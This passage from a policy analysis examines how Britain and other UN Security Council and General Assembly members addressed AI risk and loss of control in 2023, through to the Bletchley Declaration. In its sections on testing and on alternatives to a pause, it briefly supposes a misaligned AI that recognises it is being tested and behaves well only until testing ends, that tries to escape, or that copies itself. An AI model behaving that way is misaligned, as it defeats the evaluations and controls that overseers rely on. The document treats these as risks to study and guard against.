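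He then said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near term and the long term. He did not consider today's systems truly intelligent, but he argued that their lack of understanding was part of the danger. An AI system might exploit human weaknesses such as deception and distrust without knowing what a human being or death is. In the long term, people had given a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

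The near-term half of the argument is underdeveloped, because Zeng did not describe the steps between a machine that manipulates people and the death of everyone. The long-term half is a version of the misalignment problem, and it was the only explanation the Council heard that day of why a very capable system might not spare its makers. The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, a commentary from a network that studies the future, identified Zeng as the speaker who raised superintelligence and possible extinction. It also criticized the speakers for not separating today's narrow systems from general or superintelligent ones. That criticism is fair, and it applies to Cleverly as much as to the others.

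Zeng proposed that the Council set up a working group of experts on AI for peace and security to deal with near-term and long-term dangers. No member took up the suggestion.

### What the fifteen members said

The table follows the order in which members spoke. The column on control covers AI systems in general and leaves out remarks about weapons.

| Member | Control of AI itself | Was the Council the right forum? | New treaty or body |
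|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Wanted AI "safe and predictable by design"; did not mention losing control | Yes, because AI will affect the Council's work | Neither; a summit in Britain, plus existing bodies |
| Japan | Humans "can and should control AI", and not the reverse | A good start; the Council should also use AI in its own work | Neither; pointed to the G7 process and the weapons talks |
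| Mozambique | Concern that AI may no longer be safely controllable "is warranted" | Called the debate timely; gave no view on a lasting role | A treaty, if credible evidence of existential risk emerges |
| United Arab Emirates | Nothing direct; wanted rules "before it is too late" | Welcomed the topic; gave no view on a lasting role | Commonly agreed rules, but not rigid ones |
| China | No risks "beyond human control"; people must be able to press a "pause button" | Could study AI in conflicts; the UN as a whole should coordinate | Guiding principles and an international mechanism open to all |
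| United States | Nothing | Yes; wanted continued talks, including on when to act against misuse | Neither; sought support for its declaration on military AI |
| Brazil | Human oversight is essential to avoid bias and errors | Only in part; the General Assembly suits long-term talks best | Norms on autonomous weapons; nothing similar for AI in general |
| Switzerland | AI must be centred on people and never pretend to be human | Yes, guided by the General Assembly on legal questions | A common framework shared with companies and researchers |
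| Ghana | Nothing | Rules should not be left to the Council alone | Principles and frameworks; voluntary exchange of information |
| France | Nothing | Praised the UN as a framework; did not single out the Council | Standards from the 2024 Summit of the Future |
| Ecuador | Raised the "problem of alignment" | Yes; the Council cannot neglect the use of robots in conflict | A legally binding international framework |
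| Malta | Governance and control must keep pace with development | Yes; the Council has an "anticipatory role" | A global agreement on common standards |
| Gabon | Without effective control tools, AI can threaten peace | Gave no view on the Council; wanted the UN as guarantor | A UN regulatory framework with control mechanisms |
| Albania | Engineers often do not fully understand how models reach their results | Yes, in promoting standards and assessing risks | National and international safeguards; no treaty |
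| Russia | No AI system should call people's "moral and intellectual autonomy" into question | No | Opposed any supranational oversight body |

Several entries in the control column are weaker evidence of concern about AI escaping human control than they appear. Malta and Gabon used "control" to mean government regulation, which is compatible with any view of that risk. Brazil worried that faulty data would produce faulty results. Albania's ambassador described the opacity of AI models much as Clark had, but attributed warnings about the fate of civilisation to people who were "more alarmist". Only China, Mozambique and Ecuador said enough about the AI systems themselves to need a closer look.

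### China's wild horse

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, came closest to saying what Cleverly left out. He wanted ethical rules to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". His principles included "safety and controllability", and he called on states to prevent risks "beyond human control" and killing by autonomous machines. He listed the two dangers separately in the same sentence, so he was evidently not using "human control" as shorthand for the weapons debate.

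Zhang then said that states should evaluate AI systems throughout their life cycle and that humankind must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said that leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Britain was promoting evaluation at home, but Cleverly had not mentioned it, nor had he asked any company to refrain from building something.

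This sounds like close agreement with the Bletchley agenda, but Zhang did not say who would hold the pause button, and he also argued that each country should set up AI governance to suit its own national conditions. In that context, "controllability" can mean state control of the technology and what it produces, as well as human control of machines. His statement supports either reading, and probably both.

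Zhang also attacked "certain developed countries" that sought technological hegemony by building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing others' progress. He did not name them, but the obvious grievance was American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. The objection could also apply to a summit with a limited guest list, though he did not mention the British one. China wanted the UN at the centre, with full participation by developing countries. Zhang also contested Britain's claim to have been the first to bring AI to the Council's attention, saying China had done so in 2021 at an informal meeting on emerging technologies during its own presidency.

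So China went further than Britain had on the risk of losing control of AI, but it preferred a different venue. Journalists focused more on China's image of a runaway horse than on its policy. The South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*, a Reuters report, led with that image and with American criticism of the use of AI for censorship and repression.

### Mozambique's conditional treaty

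Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, opened his speech by assuring members that humans had written it. He then described the fear of losing control of AI more fully than any other member. He said AI was advancing so fast that it "may no longer be safely controllable", and that some models had already shown abilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators". He compared the situation to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and cannot make it stop.

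He overstated the facts when he described AI models as "self-programming machines" that improve themselves in a continuous loop, which was not true of the chatbots then in use. Three months later, British officials, who had far more access to the companies, reported only early signs of dangerous abilities. The claim that models have abilities their makers do not understand, which Clark had just made, is much better founded.

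Gonçalves's proposal was more careful than his description. He proposed that states negotiate an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if "credible evidence emerges" that it poses an existential risk. The United Nations press summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits this condition. In it, Gonçalves appears to say that credible evidence already exists and that an agreement is therefore crucial. The summary is marked as not being an official record, but anyone relying on it would think Mozambique was demanding a treaty immediately.

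The proposal leaves open who would decide whether the evidence was credible. Cleverly could have used this gap to argue for the shared scientific assessment that Britain later promoted at Bletchley, but he did not mention an assessment on 18 July, and Gonçalves did not propose one. If the danger is a system that people can no longer stop, convincing evidence may also arrive too late for a negotiation that takes years.

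Gonçalves ended his speech on inequality. Data, computing power, electricity and skills are unevenly spread, and he wanted a global digital pact under which advanced countries would share technology with less advanced ones.

### Ecuador's alignment problem

Among the Council members' representatives, only Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, mentioned alignment as a technical problem. He said that AI researchers were asking how to ensure that "AI's discoveries will serve us rather than destroy us", and that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked themselves the same thing.

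An atomic bomb has no aims of its own, and those physicists were worried about what governments would do with their work, while researchers who speak of alignment are usually worried about what the system itself will do. Pérez Loose may have meant both, but his comparison makes the question as much about misuse as about misalignment.

When Pérez Loose warned of an "existential challenge" that the Council could not neglect, he was referring to the "robotization of conflicts", so his warning belongs with the debate about weapons. Ecuador wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons wherever humans could not keep sufficient control of them. He also said that ethical principles were not enough and that the answer was a legally binding international framework for AI. He said this between two remarks about weapons, so its scope is uncertain. If he meant AI in general, Ecuador asked for more binding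 law than any other member.

### Whether the Council was the right place

Security Council Report had predicted disagreement about the forum, and it came from three members with different reasons.

Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out a paragraph on AI's risks and opportunities, then said ChatGPT had written it, to illustrate his point that the technology was moving faster than anyone's understanding of it. He thought it premature to see AI "primarily through a lens of international peace and security", because civilians had developed most of it and its largest effects would come from peaceful use. He cautioned members not to "overly securitize" the subject by concentrating discussion in the Council, and said the General Assembly was best suited to a long-term discussion. He also pointed to an existing working group on the security of information technology, open to all UN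 members.

França Danese called the meeting a good start and wanted the Council to stay ready to respond to incidents. He was more specific than Cleverly about weapons, citing reports that AI-assisted systems had devised new poisonous chemical compounds within hours and warning against linking AI to nuclear weapons. Brazil accepted that AI posed a security danger but thought that the Council's fifteen members should not write the rules.

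Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, took a similar position on more practical grounds. He said the wider membership had "an equal stake" in AI's development, and that it would be difficult to limit the technology without global consensus. He seems to have meant that rules made by a few governments would not apply where others build or buy AI. Ghana was most worried about autonomous weapons, arguing that when one state gains an advantage, others are driven to cancel it, as happened with atomic weapons. Agyeman suggested that states voluntarily tell one another about their AI-enabled systems and policies to reduce the chance of an unintended war.

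Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, said that the Council had a duty to monitor AI's threat to peace but should follow the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework. Brazil and Ghana could both have accepted this compromise without much trouble.

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy objected to the subject of the meeting. He said that the concept note contained no concrete arguments for a link between AI and international security, only a "disparate set of technological trends", and called a generic link "somewhat artificial". He argued that experts should first establish what the threats were, which might take years, and that they were already discussing military AI and cyber security elsewhere.

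Polyanskiy had some grounds for criticising the concept note, which gave few examples, but other speakers supplied them. Guterres said that AI-enabled attacks were already hitting peacekeeping operations. France's ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, cited disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic, and Russia's own in the war in Ukraine. Polyanskiy also weakened his argument by asking an AI system whether AI threatened international peace. He claimed that its answer supported him, but the answer he read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats.

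The rest of his speech suggests that Russia's objection was partly political. He accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies and said that the main danger came from "unscrupulous champions of AI" in the so-called advanced democracies. He spoke at length about the gap between rich and poor countries, citing figures on internet access and the cost of smartphones in Africa and South Asia. He opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and wanted governments to agree on the rules as equals.

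Russia's position resembled Britain's. Britain had also asked for no new structures, and Cleverly had not mentioned Guterres's proposal for a UN agency. Russia was concerned about sovereignty, however, and Britain about duplication. Both countries hold vetoes in the Council, and neither supported the agency. No other member endorsed it by name, though China's ambassador called many of Guterres's proposals worthy of study.

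### How much support Britain had

Cleverly's warnings about misuse were uncontroversial. All fifteen members except Brazil and Ecuador mentioned false information, and even Russia treated it as a problem, though it blamed the West. Brazil and Albania shared his concern that AI might help people design weapons of mass destruction, and Ecuador was alarmed by a possible link between AI and nuclear arms.

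The United States supported this part of the British case but little else. Its representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, listed misinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses, and said that no state should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He described domestic measures, including President Biden's meeting with AI companies in May and a voluntary risk framework from the government's standards institute. He did not discuss loss of control, although several heads of American AI companies had signed the warning about extinction seven weeks earlier. He went further than Cleverly on the Council's role, welcoming more talks about "when and how to take action" against governments or armed groups that misuse AI, which Cleverly had not asked for.

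Control over weapons was the other broad concern. Eleven of the other fourteen members raised autonomous weapons or military autonomy, and most of them asked for human control, new rules or both. Ecuador and Malta wanted outright bans on at least some autonomous weapons, and Switzerland wanted prohibitions and restrictions. Cleverly mentioned only moral questions about accountability, but the British government had set out to start a different debate.

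China and Mozambique explicitly raised the risk of losing control of AI itself. Japan's minister, Shunsuke Takei, asked whether people had "the self-discipline to control it" and answered that they could and should. On a strict count, two of the fourteen other members raised the risk; including Japan and Ecuador, four did. Cleverly had not stated a British position on this point, so these members were not supporting one. They arrived at the concern on their own or with help from the briefers. The silence of the other ten is hard to interpret, because neither the concept note nor the chair's statement included a question about loss of control.

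Britain's cautious approach to regulation met with goodwill. Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates warned against overly rigid rules that would hold back innovation, especially in emerging economies, which was close to the British white paper's argument. More members leaned towards stronger regulation. Malta wanted a global agreement, Gabon a UN framework with control mechanisms, and Ecuador binding law.

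The summit drew the least response. Massoud, in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, presented the meeting as part of Britain's bid for a global leadership role, but none of the other fourteen members, including the United States, mentioned the summit Cleverly had just announced. Clark was the only other speaker who did. The concept note had left it out, so diplomats who had prepared their statements in advance may have had nothing to say about it. The meeting gave British officials almost nothing to quote when seeking support for Bletchley.

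According to Security Council Report, the Council did not hold its second formal meeting on AI until December 2024, when the United States held the presidency. Albania and the United Arab Emirates had organised an informal meeting a year earlier on AI's effect on hate speech and false information.

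## September 2023: Oliver Dowden's speech to the General Assembly

After Cleverly's statement in July, Britain still had no declared position at the UN on whether people might lose control of AI. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, stated one on the evening of Friday 22 September 2023, when he gave Britain's speech in the general debate.

Dowden, a close ally of Rishi Sunak, led the delegation and gave the speech because the prime minister did not attend. Sunak blamed pressures on his diary, and critics accused him of snubbing the event, according to LBC's *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN* (2023), a Press Association report. Dowden had already joined President Zelensky of Ukraine in criticising Russia at the Security Council that Wednesday, and he held a series of meetings with technology companies during the trip.

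Sunak's absence did not help Dowden's message to the Assembly that the prime minister had put AI safety "at the forefront of his ambitions". It was also an awkward week for a British minister to speak about the long term, because Sunak had just relaxed several climate targets, including delaying a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years. Dowden had to defend the decision to an interviewer in New York.

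The United Nations recording, *United Kingdom* (2023), lasts a little over nineteen minutes. Dowden spent about 300 words on the earthquake in Morocco, the floods in Libya, climate change, migration and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He called these "the issues of the moment" and spent the rest of the speech on AI.

### What Dowden argued

Dowden began by saying that no one knew much about where AI was heading. He compared people at the frontier of AI to Edison before the electric light and Tim Berners-Lee before the first email, who suspected that their work would be powerful but could not have pictured the results. (Berners-Lee invented the web, which came almost two decades after email.) Governments therefore had to quickly understand AI and learn to govern it, he argued.

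Dowden said AI might deliver the energy efficiency needed to beat climate change, raise crop yields and detect the signs of a pandemic. He claimed that every challenge before that year's Assembly "could be improved or even solved by AI", but gave no evidence for this. Both these promises and his warnings assumed that AI would soon be far more capable than anything on sale in 2023, so a delegate who doubted this had reason to discount both.

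The dangers he described as already present were all cases of misuse: teenagers hacking bank details, terrorists attacking government systems, criminals duping voters with faked video, and "even states suppressing their peoples". He then asked his audience to think about "agentic" frontier AI, with the potential to surpass humanity's collective intelligence and defy its understanding. No such system existed in 2023, but he said many people argued that the makers of this technology already did not know how it worked, and could not explain why a model did what it did or predict what it would do.

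Dowden next said that the companies' stated aim was to build superintelligence, and that some of the people working on it thought it was only a few years away. This was a rather stronger claim than the companies usually made about themselves. OpenAI's charter, for example, sets the goal of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

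Speaking for Britain, Dowden rejected a pause in AI development in front of the whole UN membership. "I do not believe we can hold back the tide", he said, despite "the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year", which must mean the pause letter of March and the appeals around it. His reason was that a worldwide race had begun, in which companies and countries would "push the boundaries as far and fast as possible". He applauded the companies' safety work and voluntary commitments, but he evidently did not expect these to slow the race.

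Governments usually regulate a technology after it has spread. Dowden argued that if AI was going to advance at this speed whatever governments did, they would have to develop safeguards "in a parallel process" with the technology, and that global regulation was falling behind. He was blunter in an interview that he and Cleverly gave to the Financial Times that week, which Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023) reprinted. He said that governments had been too slow with social media, and that with AI "we cannot do it after the event".

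Last, Dowden said that technology companies "must not mark their own homework" when it came to checking the models, and that only nation states could assure people that the gravest national security concerns had been dealt with. (The government's web version garbles this sentence; the script filed with the United Nations is clearer.) He did not say why only states could do this, but a fair reason is that testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

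Dowden called Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce the first body of its kind in the world. He said it had brought together Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American researcher known for his work on alignment, with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He wanted the Taskforce to become permanent, "with an international offer", but did not say what the offer would consist of.

### Misuse, misadventure or misalignment

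Dowden introduced his three sources of risk with the word "therefore", as though they followed from developers' ignorance of their own systems. Two of them do follow from it. If developers cannot predict what a system will do, people will rely on it where it fails, which is misadventure. Developers will also have trouble telling whether it has picked up aims they never intended, which is misalignment.

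Misuse is different because criminals can misuse a technology that is thoroughly understood, and they often prefer such a technology. Ignorance matters here mainly because a company may release a model without knowing that it can help with a cyberattack, for example, and find out when attackers use it for one.

The three dangers call for different remedies. Governments can reduce misuse by restricting who has access to a dangerous model, but this does nothing about misalignment, since the model may be just as badly aligned when only its owner uses it. Dowden asked the Assembly to "preempt all of these possibilities" and did not separate the remedies.

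Still, "misalignment" was a new word for Britain at the UN, absent from its papers of April and July and from Cleverly's statement.

### "Losing control of the machines themselves"

About two-thirds of the way through the speech, Dowden said Britain wanted to use the summit to look at "the most serious possible risks". He named the undermining of biosecurity, cyberattacks, and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves", the phrase journalists remembered the speech for. This was Britain's first explicit statement about loss of control in any of the three UN forums.

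The word "themselves" makes it fairly clear that Dowden meant a situation in which nobody has control, unlike the hijacking described in the July concept note, where somebody still does. The phrase is also unlikely to be about weapons, because he did not mention autonomous weapons anywhere in the speech. The British government had used "control" in other senses at the UN that year, but Dowden's use matches that of its officials in the October discussion paper.

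Dowden did not explain how loss of control might happen, though other parts of his speech contained the elements of an explanation. He had spoken of agents cleverer than humanity, of developers unable to predict them and of objectives that differ from human ones. Together, these amount to the standard argument that a misaligned system might resist correction. He had also described competition that could lead people to hand over decisions bit by bit, which is the gradual path to loss of control. But he never connected these remarks to the danger he named. Britain first raised loss of control at the UN in a nine-word phrase, the last item in a list of topics for a meeting elsewhere.

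Dowden still went much further than Cleverly had in July, when Cleverly only mentioned "risks to humanity". The two ministers also differed, probably without noticing, on predictability. In July one of Britain's four principles was that AI should be "safe and predictable by design". Nine weeks later Dowden said that many people believed AI's designers could not predict it. If they were right, no frontier model met Britain's own standard. Dowden did not draw this conclusion or mention the four principles.

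Both Cleverly and Dowden used the image of a tide. In July, Cleverly had closed with Brutus's speech from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, about the tide in human affairs that leads to fortune for those who take it at the flood, as an invitation to act boldly. In September, Dowden used the image to argue that nobody could hold the tide back. Ministers had not become pessimistic, and Dowden was if anything more extravagant than Cleverly about the benefits.

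Neither the British documents nor the press coverage explains the change. The setting may account for some of it, because speakers at the Security Council have to relate AI to the threats that states and armed groups pose to each other, while a minister in the general debate can choose any subject. The approaching summit probably mattered more. Ministers had to explain why they were inviting governments to Bletchley Park to discuss a narrow set of extreme risks, and loss of control was one of the two on the agenda.

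### His reply to the charge of science fiction

Dowden answered anyone who thought the warnings sensationalist or "in the realm of science-fiction" by reading out the one-sentence statement on extinction from May. He said he did not claim to be an expert, but that governments would put their citizens in peril if they were to "ignore this expert consensus".

The statement has some force as a reply to the charge of science fiction. It shows that people who build and study these systems took the danger seriously, and a minister with no technical training can reasonably give that some weight. But it is poor evidence for loss of control, the particular danger Dowden had just named. It refers to extinction and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't mention loss of control, so somebody who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it.

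"Consensus" was also too strong. Hundreds of people had signed, but Meta's leaders had not, and five weeks later British officials wrote in the discussion paper that many experts thought catastrophic loss of control very unlikely.

Dowden also treated the two appeals oddly. He set aside the March letter as a plea from "some experts", but presented the May statement as an expert consensus that was dangerous for governments to ignore. The signatories overlapped, and Bengio, whom Dowden proudly named as a member of the taskforce, had signed both. Dowden could easily have argued that one can accept the problem the May statement identifies and doubt the remedy the March letter prescribes, but he did not do so in the speech.

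Dowden gave a better answer elsewhere. He said AI would be a tool for both good and ill, and that governments should prepare for both and "insure against the latter". People insure against events they think unlikely, without waiting for experts to agree on the odds. By that reasoning, a minister needs to believe only that loss of control is possible and that precautions are a small burden compared with the damage. This argument is more modest than an appeal to consensus, and it would still have held after the discussion paper came out.

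### Whether a race leaves room for safeguards

Dowden's reason for rejecting a pause creates a difficulty for what he proposed instead. If testers in a government laboratory found that a new model gave real help with biological weapons, or that it deceived them, the obvious response would be to delay its release until somebody had fixed it, and perhaps to stop training a larger version. That would be a small pause. If competition is so strong that no company or country will hold back, it is hard to see why anyone would do so at this point either, and testing that never slows anyone down is unlikely to protect against much.

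The argument from competition counts more heavily against a general pause than against stopping only models that fail a test. The March letter asked every laboratory to stop for six months, whatever its models were like. A test disrupts the industry much less, and a company may accept it more readily if its rivals have to take it too. But somebody needs the power to stop a model that fails. Dowden did not tell the Assembly what would happen to such a model, and the taskforce had no legal power to block a release.

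Sunak said that autumn that the UK would "not rush to regulate". The Institute for Government, a London think tank, contrasted this with his government's activity abroad and warned that Britain might have little influence over global rules if the United States and the European Union worked out prescriptive ones between them. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told PoliticsHome in October that Britain would produce "very, very targeted regulation" when the evidence justified it. Like Dowden, he cited the slow progress of rules for social media. But regulation that waits for evidence of a specific harm comes after the event, which Dowden had said was not an option.

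A defender of the government could argue that the parallel process Dowden had in mind was testing, and that law would follow once testers knew what to look for. That order is reasonable, but it means that in September 2023 the safeguards he was offering the world consisted of measurement, with no consequences yet attached to the results.

Dowden also did not discuss the options between a pause and an open race. James W. Phillips, writing in The Spectator, suggested that the government promote a cap on the computing power used to train models, to slow the models' growth. He also wanted physical security around advanced models, including "kill switches" in case one tried to escape. A cap would be hard to agree and harder to enforce. But training the largest models takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few firms can make, so governments could in principle control the supply. Whether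 AI development can be slowed depends partly on whether anyone tries this, but Dowden treated the question as settled.

Three years later, the heads of two leading laboratories called for AI progress to slow. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI. Both were among the people Dowden had expected to move as fast as possible, though their calls do not prove that anyone can slow down.

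### Testing systems that nobody can predict

Testing a system may seem pointless if its makers cannot predict what it will do, since a model that behaves well one day might behave badly the next.

That takes Dowden's claim too literally. In 2023, developers' trouble with prediction was mostly about which skills a larger model would have, and they could measure those skills once the model existed. Not knowing how a model works is a reason to test it more. Medicine offers a rough parallel. Doctors used several drugs safely for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown what they did.

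Some researchers thought politicians exaggerated how little was known about AI. When Sunak argued in October that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this "overly bleak". In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he pointed to a large body of research that explains how AI works and maps its social and ethical risks. He was responding to Sunak, but Dowden had argued from the same premise. Unlike the government, Mittelstadt concluded that enough was already known to regulate AI. However, he was considering a wider set of harms than those on the Bletchley agenda, and a good understanding of biased lending software would not help much with an agent that copies itself.

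Of Dowden's three dangers, testing works best for misuse, because red-teamers can ask a model for help with an attack and see whether the help is any good. A success proves that the model has the skill, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the testers may have asked badly and users with more time may do better.

Testing for accidents catches the common failures but misses those that arise only in conditions nobody thought to recreate, such as a difficult night at a hospital. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), participants in that year's meetings were still asking for more data from real-world deployment and for independent evaluation beyond the government safety institutes.

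Testing is weakest at detecting misalignment and the loss of control that might follow from it. Unlike a drug in a trial, a capable system with aims of its own might work out that it was being tested and behave well until the testing ended. Tests before release also come too late if the danger arises while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Dowden presented external red-teaming as "critical to building confidence" in frontier models, which is fair for biology and hacking. For loss of control, a clean test result in 2023 would have justified much less confidence, and testers who understood this would have had to tell the public.

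Jack Clark had told the Security Council in July that there were no agreed standards for testing frontier AI systems. Dowden presented the taskforce as the beginning of an answer, which it was. He stopped slightly short of claiming that Britain already had the means to reassure the world, which would have been too strong, and said that the taskforce was "developing the capacity".

### Liberal democracies and an appeal to all nations

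Near the end of the speech, Dowden said it was important to build this testing capacity "in liberal, democratic countries", because many of the best technologies came from places where people could speak freely and exchange ideas, and because a culture of rules and transparency was essential to making AI safe. He closed by calling on the nations to work together and to be "truly – the United Nations".

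By the usual measures, most of the 193 governments Dowden was addressing were not liberal democracies. They would be expected to trust test results from a group they could not join, and many of the democracies had no frontier models or testers either. In July China's ambassador had complained to the Security Council about "exclusive small clubs", and this passage would have confirmed his suspicions.

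Dowden's list of partners also suggests this. Cleverly had named eight bodies and processes in July. Dowden named three of these, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD, along with "like-minded allies" in the UN. Those he left out included UNESCO, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications. China belongs to these three but not to the three he kept. He may have shortened the list only to save time.

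His position has some merit. Most of the leading companies were in the United States and Britain, so testers could get access to the models there. His point about transparency is also serious, because outsiders are more likely to learn of an embarrassing result in a country with a free press. But Dowden had just recommended the taskforce on the strength of its links with GCHQ. An intelligence agency's findings about which models can help build a weapon are the sort that a government does not publish, so other countries would have to trust Britain's account of them.

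Dowden was more practical in the Financial Times interview. Ministers had first described the summit as one for "like-minded countries" but had then invited China. This angered some Conservative MPs, particularly after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China", Dowden said, though he admitted he was still "working through" the form its participation would take. He said there would be differences with countries that had "less liberal democratic models". Cleverly added that nobody could pretend China would not be active in AI, and that the UK was "very much leading" the global response.

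The two statements are compatible if democracies were to do the testing while everyone who mattered, including China, discussed the risks. This leaves unclear who would test a Chinese model, and how. Presumably China would, but Dowden's remark about liberal democracies implies that he would not entirely trust the results. He did not mention the invitation to China in the speech, so the Assembly heard only the part of his position that left countries out.

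He also said nothing about the UN's own plans. That Tuesday, Guterres had told the Assembly that he would appoint his advisory board on AI that month, and the Global Digital Compact was due for negotiation the following year. Dowden called for "a new form of multilateralism" and for meetings more than once a year, and said governments might not yet know "even the fora" in which they should settle these questions. In April his officials had asked the UN not to create new structures, but Dowden was now telling the UN about structures Britain was creating at home and at Bletchley.

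### How the speech went down

The Press Association picked up the phrase about losing control. Its report, published in The Independent as Daly (2023), *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, also put that danger in its opening sentence. Daly wrote that Dowden had "laid out a dystopian future", which overstates the bleakness of a speech that spent so long on crop yields and chronic disease. The agency's preview that morning, based on extracts from the speech, had not included the phrase. It concentrated on regulation and on companies marking their own homework, and suggested that governments "must wrest some control over AI from tech firms", using "control" in another sense that is more familiar in politics.

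Foreign coverage varied in emphasis. The Associated Press report, which Newsday (2023) carried, described Britain's bid for leadership alongside the efforts of the European Union and the UN. It said the EU had already "passed" rules graded by risk, though the EU did not finally adopt them until 2024, and that large European companies, including Airbus and Heineken, had signed a letter opposing them. Arab News' *UK deputy PM warns of risks of AI in UN speech* (2023) covered the risks at some length, but its examples were the present-day threats of hackers, terrorists and deepfakes, and it left out loss of control.

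The UN's own coverage only partly conveyed the warning. UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* mentioned "the potential loss of control over AI systems", but listed it as an example of misuse, along with hacking and deepfakes. The phrase "the machines themselves" should have prevented that confusion. The UN press office's overview of the day, *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, introduced Dowden "on a positive note", with his remarks about AI solving every challenge and being a democratising tool, so a diplomat who read only that overview would have thought Britain's contribution was cheerful.

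None of the other leaders in the overview responded to the British proposal, and several could not have, because they spoke earlier in the day. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, took a position consistent with Dowden's, saying that nations must deal with AI's dangers quickly and together so that a promised utopia did not turn into a dystopia. Robert Abela of Malta used a phrase close to Dowden's. He said it might seem that "technology is in charge" and that society had lost control, but that the effect could be good if leaders made the right decisions. He was referring to the general feeling that change is happening too fast, and went on to describe Malta's pilot projects in health care and traffic management.

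Other speakers were concerned with autonomous weapons. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, warned that they would leave leaders with far less time to decide and upset assumptions about deterrence. Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, feared that organised criminals would acquire them, and asked for a binding ban on lethal ones by 2026. Like Dowden, who spoke the same day, Browne expected his audience to accuse him of fiction, and told them, "This isn't the plot of a dystopian novel".

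Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted rules to ensure that people used AI righteously. She also said that AI was not an immediate concern for many, and that 735 million people had gone hungry the year before.

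## November 2023 to May 2024: the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the UN

The summit that Dowden had described to the General Assembly met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. Britain secured its whole agenda there without a UN negotiation. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), 50% more than officials had planned for. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. On the second, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should help to test new models before release, and all the countries present welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on frontier AI.

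### Control and alignment in the Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mentions control twice. The signatories first named two possible sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They later encouraged developers and others to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

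Both phrases are much softer than Dowden's "losing control of the machines themselves". An "issue of control" could be a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can switch off. In the first passage the signatories also linked control to alignment, so the passage covers a system that pursues aims nobody chose. It hardly covers the gradual process that British officials had described a week earlier, in which obedient systems become too useful to remove.

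Three sentences after the first mention of control, however, they accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". A government that believed only in the danger from terrorists would have found the words "or unintentional" hard to sign. Britain had never put anything this strong to the Security Council in writing. The signatories gave the same reason for concern that Clark and Dowden had given at the UN, that nobody fully understands what these models can do and so their abilities are hard to predict. The fields that worried them most, though, were cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, where the main danger is misuse.

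In the Chair's Summary, which Britain issued in its own name, officials wrote that participants had found misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had to agree on, used a vaguer phrase than "loss of control". Somebody may have objected to the term during the drafting, or the drafters may have avoided it in advance, but the published documents do not show which.

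The discussion seems to have been calm. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that delegates thought current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk. They also resolved to define a set of decisions that people should not hand to an AI system. That would have addressed gradual loss of control, which the Declaration's sentence on alignment barely touches, but it did not become one of the Declaration's commitments.

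### What the signatories said about the UN

The Declaration uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times. The signatories resolved to work through these forums, help them share research and keep up a dialogue with them, but did not name any. The Declaration mentions the UN only in connection with its Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for reducing poverty and improving health and education by 2030. It does not mention the Global Digital Compact or the UN Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres had launched the week before.

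The emphasis on existing bodies was consistent with April, when British officials had asked the UN not to create new structures. By November, however, Britain was creating its own, including a series of summits, a national testing institute and an international panel for the scientific report. Britain could fairly answer that none of these was a UN body or had power over other states.

The promises were also loose. Countries would identify and understand frontier risks and act "as appropriate". They could classify risks according to "national circumstances", wording close to what China's ambassador had used in the Security Council in July. This also suited Britain, whose ministers did not want regulations set by others either.

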